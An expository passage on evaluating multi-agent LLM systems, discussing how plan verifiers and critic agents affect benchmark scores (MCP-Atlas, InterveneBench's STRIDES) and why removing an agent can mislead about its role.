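A checking agent's value also depends on how capable it is. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a verifier that reads the plan before the executor starts. It checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out and whether the steps are in a workable order. If it finds a concrete defect, the planner revises the plan, up to twice. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool use, and the executor was always MiniMax-M2.7.

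| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 is the better planner. GLM-5.1 gained 13.9 points when GPT-5.4 checked its plans, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from checking its own plans and did worse when GLM-5.1 checked them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner. "Only" is a little too strong, since GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, though it was still less accurate than GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier.

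These scores show that the verifier influences the result, since accuracy changes when only the verifier changes, but they don't show what it contributes. Its comments may contain so much of a better plan that GPT-5.4 is in effect planning through GLM-5.1. That would explain why planning ability matters so much, but it would make "the verifier checks the plan" a poor description. A tester could replace each critique with a bare rejection, so that GLM-5.1 revises without advice. If most of the gain disappeared, it would have come from the advice in the critiques rather than the decision to reject.

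### What removing an agent can show

Researchers often assess an agent's role by deleting the agent and comparing scores. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with STRIDES, a team of seven agents that designs studies of public policies. Given a tax reform, for example, the team must choose a statistical method, suitable groups to compare and the variables to measure. One agent writes code and runs it on invented data. A critic compares the results with the team's theory and can send the design back for revision, until it approves the design or the rounds run out. A model grades the final design against that of a published study.

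The test set had 74 studies from 2025. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Single model | Team without the critic | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.578 | 0.623 | 0.665 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.590 | 0.621 |
| Grok 4 | 0.464 | 0.573 | 0.580 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.415 | 0.468 | 0.519 |

Removing the critic lowered the overall score for all twelve models that Shi and colleagues tested, by between 0.007 and 0.102. The figures for Qwen3-235B look doubtful. Its seven component scores are each 1.10 times the single model's corresponding scores without the critic and 1.18 times with it, to within 0.002, and separate measurements would hardly ever match so closely. The overall score also fell for all eleven other models. If the critic made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,048, but the true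 chance is higher because every model worked on the same 74 studies.

The critic therefore very probably contributes to the score, but the drop does not show that it does so by vetoing bad designs. Removing the critic removes its verdicts, its comments and the extra rounds of work that follow a rejection, any of which could have been raising the score. Even a critic that rejected designs at random might help by giving the other agents another attempt.

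When Shi and colleagues ran Kimi K2 alone and kept the best of six answers, its score rose from 0.415 to 0.446, well short of the full team's 0.519. Extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the team's advantage. But this result doesn't show how much of the gain from adding the critic, from 0.468 to 0.519, comes from the critic's judgment rather than from extra attempts.

An overall score can also hide the harm an agent does. One component rates explanations of the direction of the policy's effect and the reasons for it. Excluding Qwen3-235B, that component rose for seven of the eleven models when the critic was absent. For Grok 4 it almost doubled, from 0.327 to 0.643, while the overall score barely changed.

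Removing roles sometimes changes more than the experimenter intends. Yang and colleagues showed this with a second role-free team, whose prompt left out the evaluator's feedback. With gemma-4, this team recovered from 5 per cent of wrong first answers, compared with 22 per cent for the team with roles. When the prompt included the feedback, the role-free team recovered from 61 per cent. It had done worse at first because removing the role prompts had also removed the feedback, so the first comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that roles are essential for correcting mistakes.

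Removing an agent can also fail to reveal its influence. In system C, whose executor screens plans itself, deleting the critic would let no unsafe plan through, although a false veto from the critic would still stop a safe one. The result also depends on what the connecting code does when no verdict arrives. Deleting the critic has the same effect as inserting a "pass" into every run if the code treats a missing verdict as approval, but the same effect as a permanent veto if the code waits for approval.

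To test whether the critic in STRIDES works by veto, an experimenter would keep it in place and change only its verdict. In one trial, the experimenter would change a rejection to an approval and check whether the flawed design is accepted. In another, the experimenter would change an approval to a rejection, without adding comments, and check whether the other agents revise the design and whether the revision improves it.
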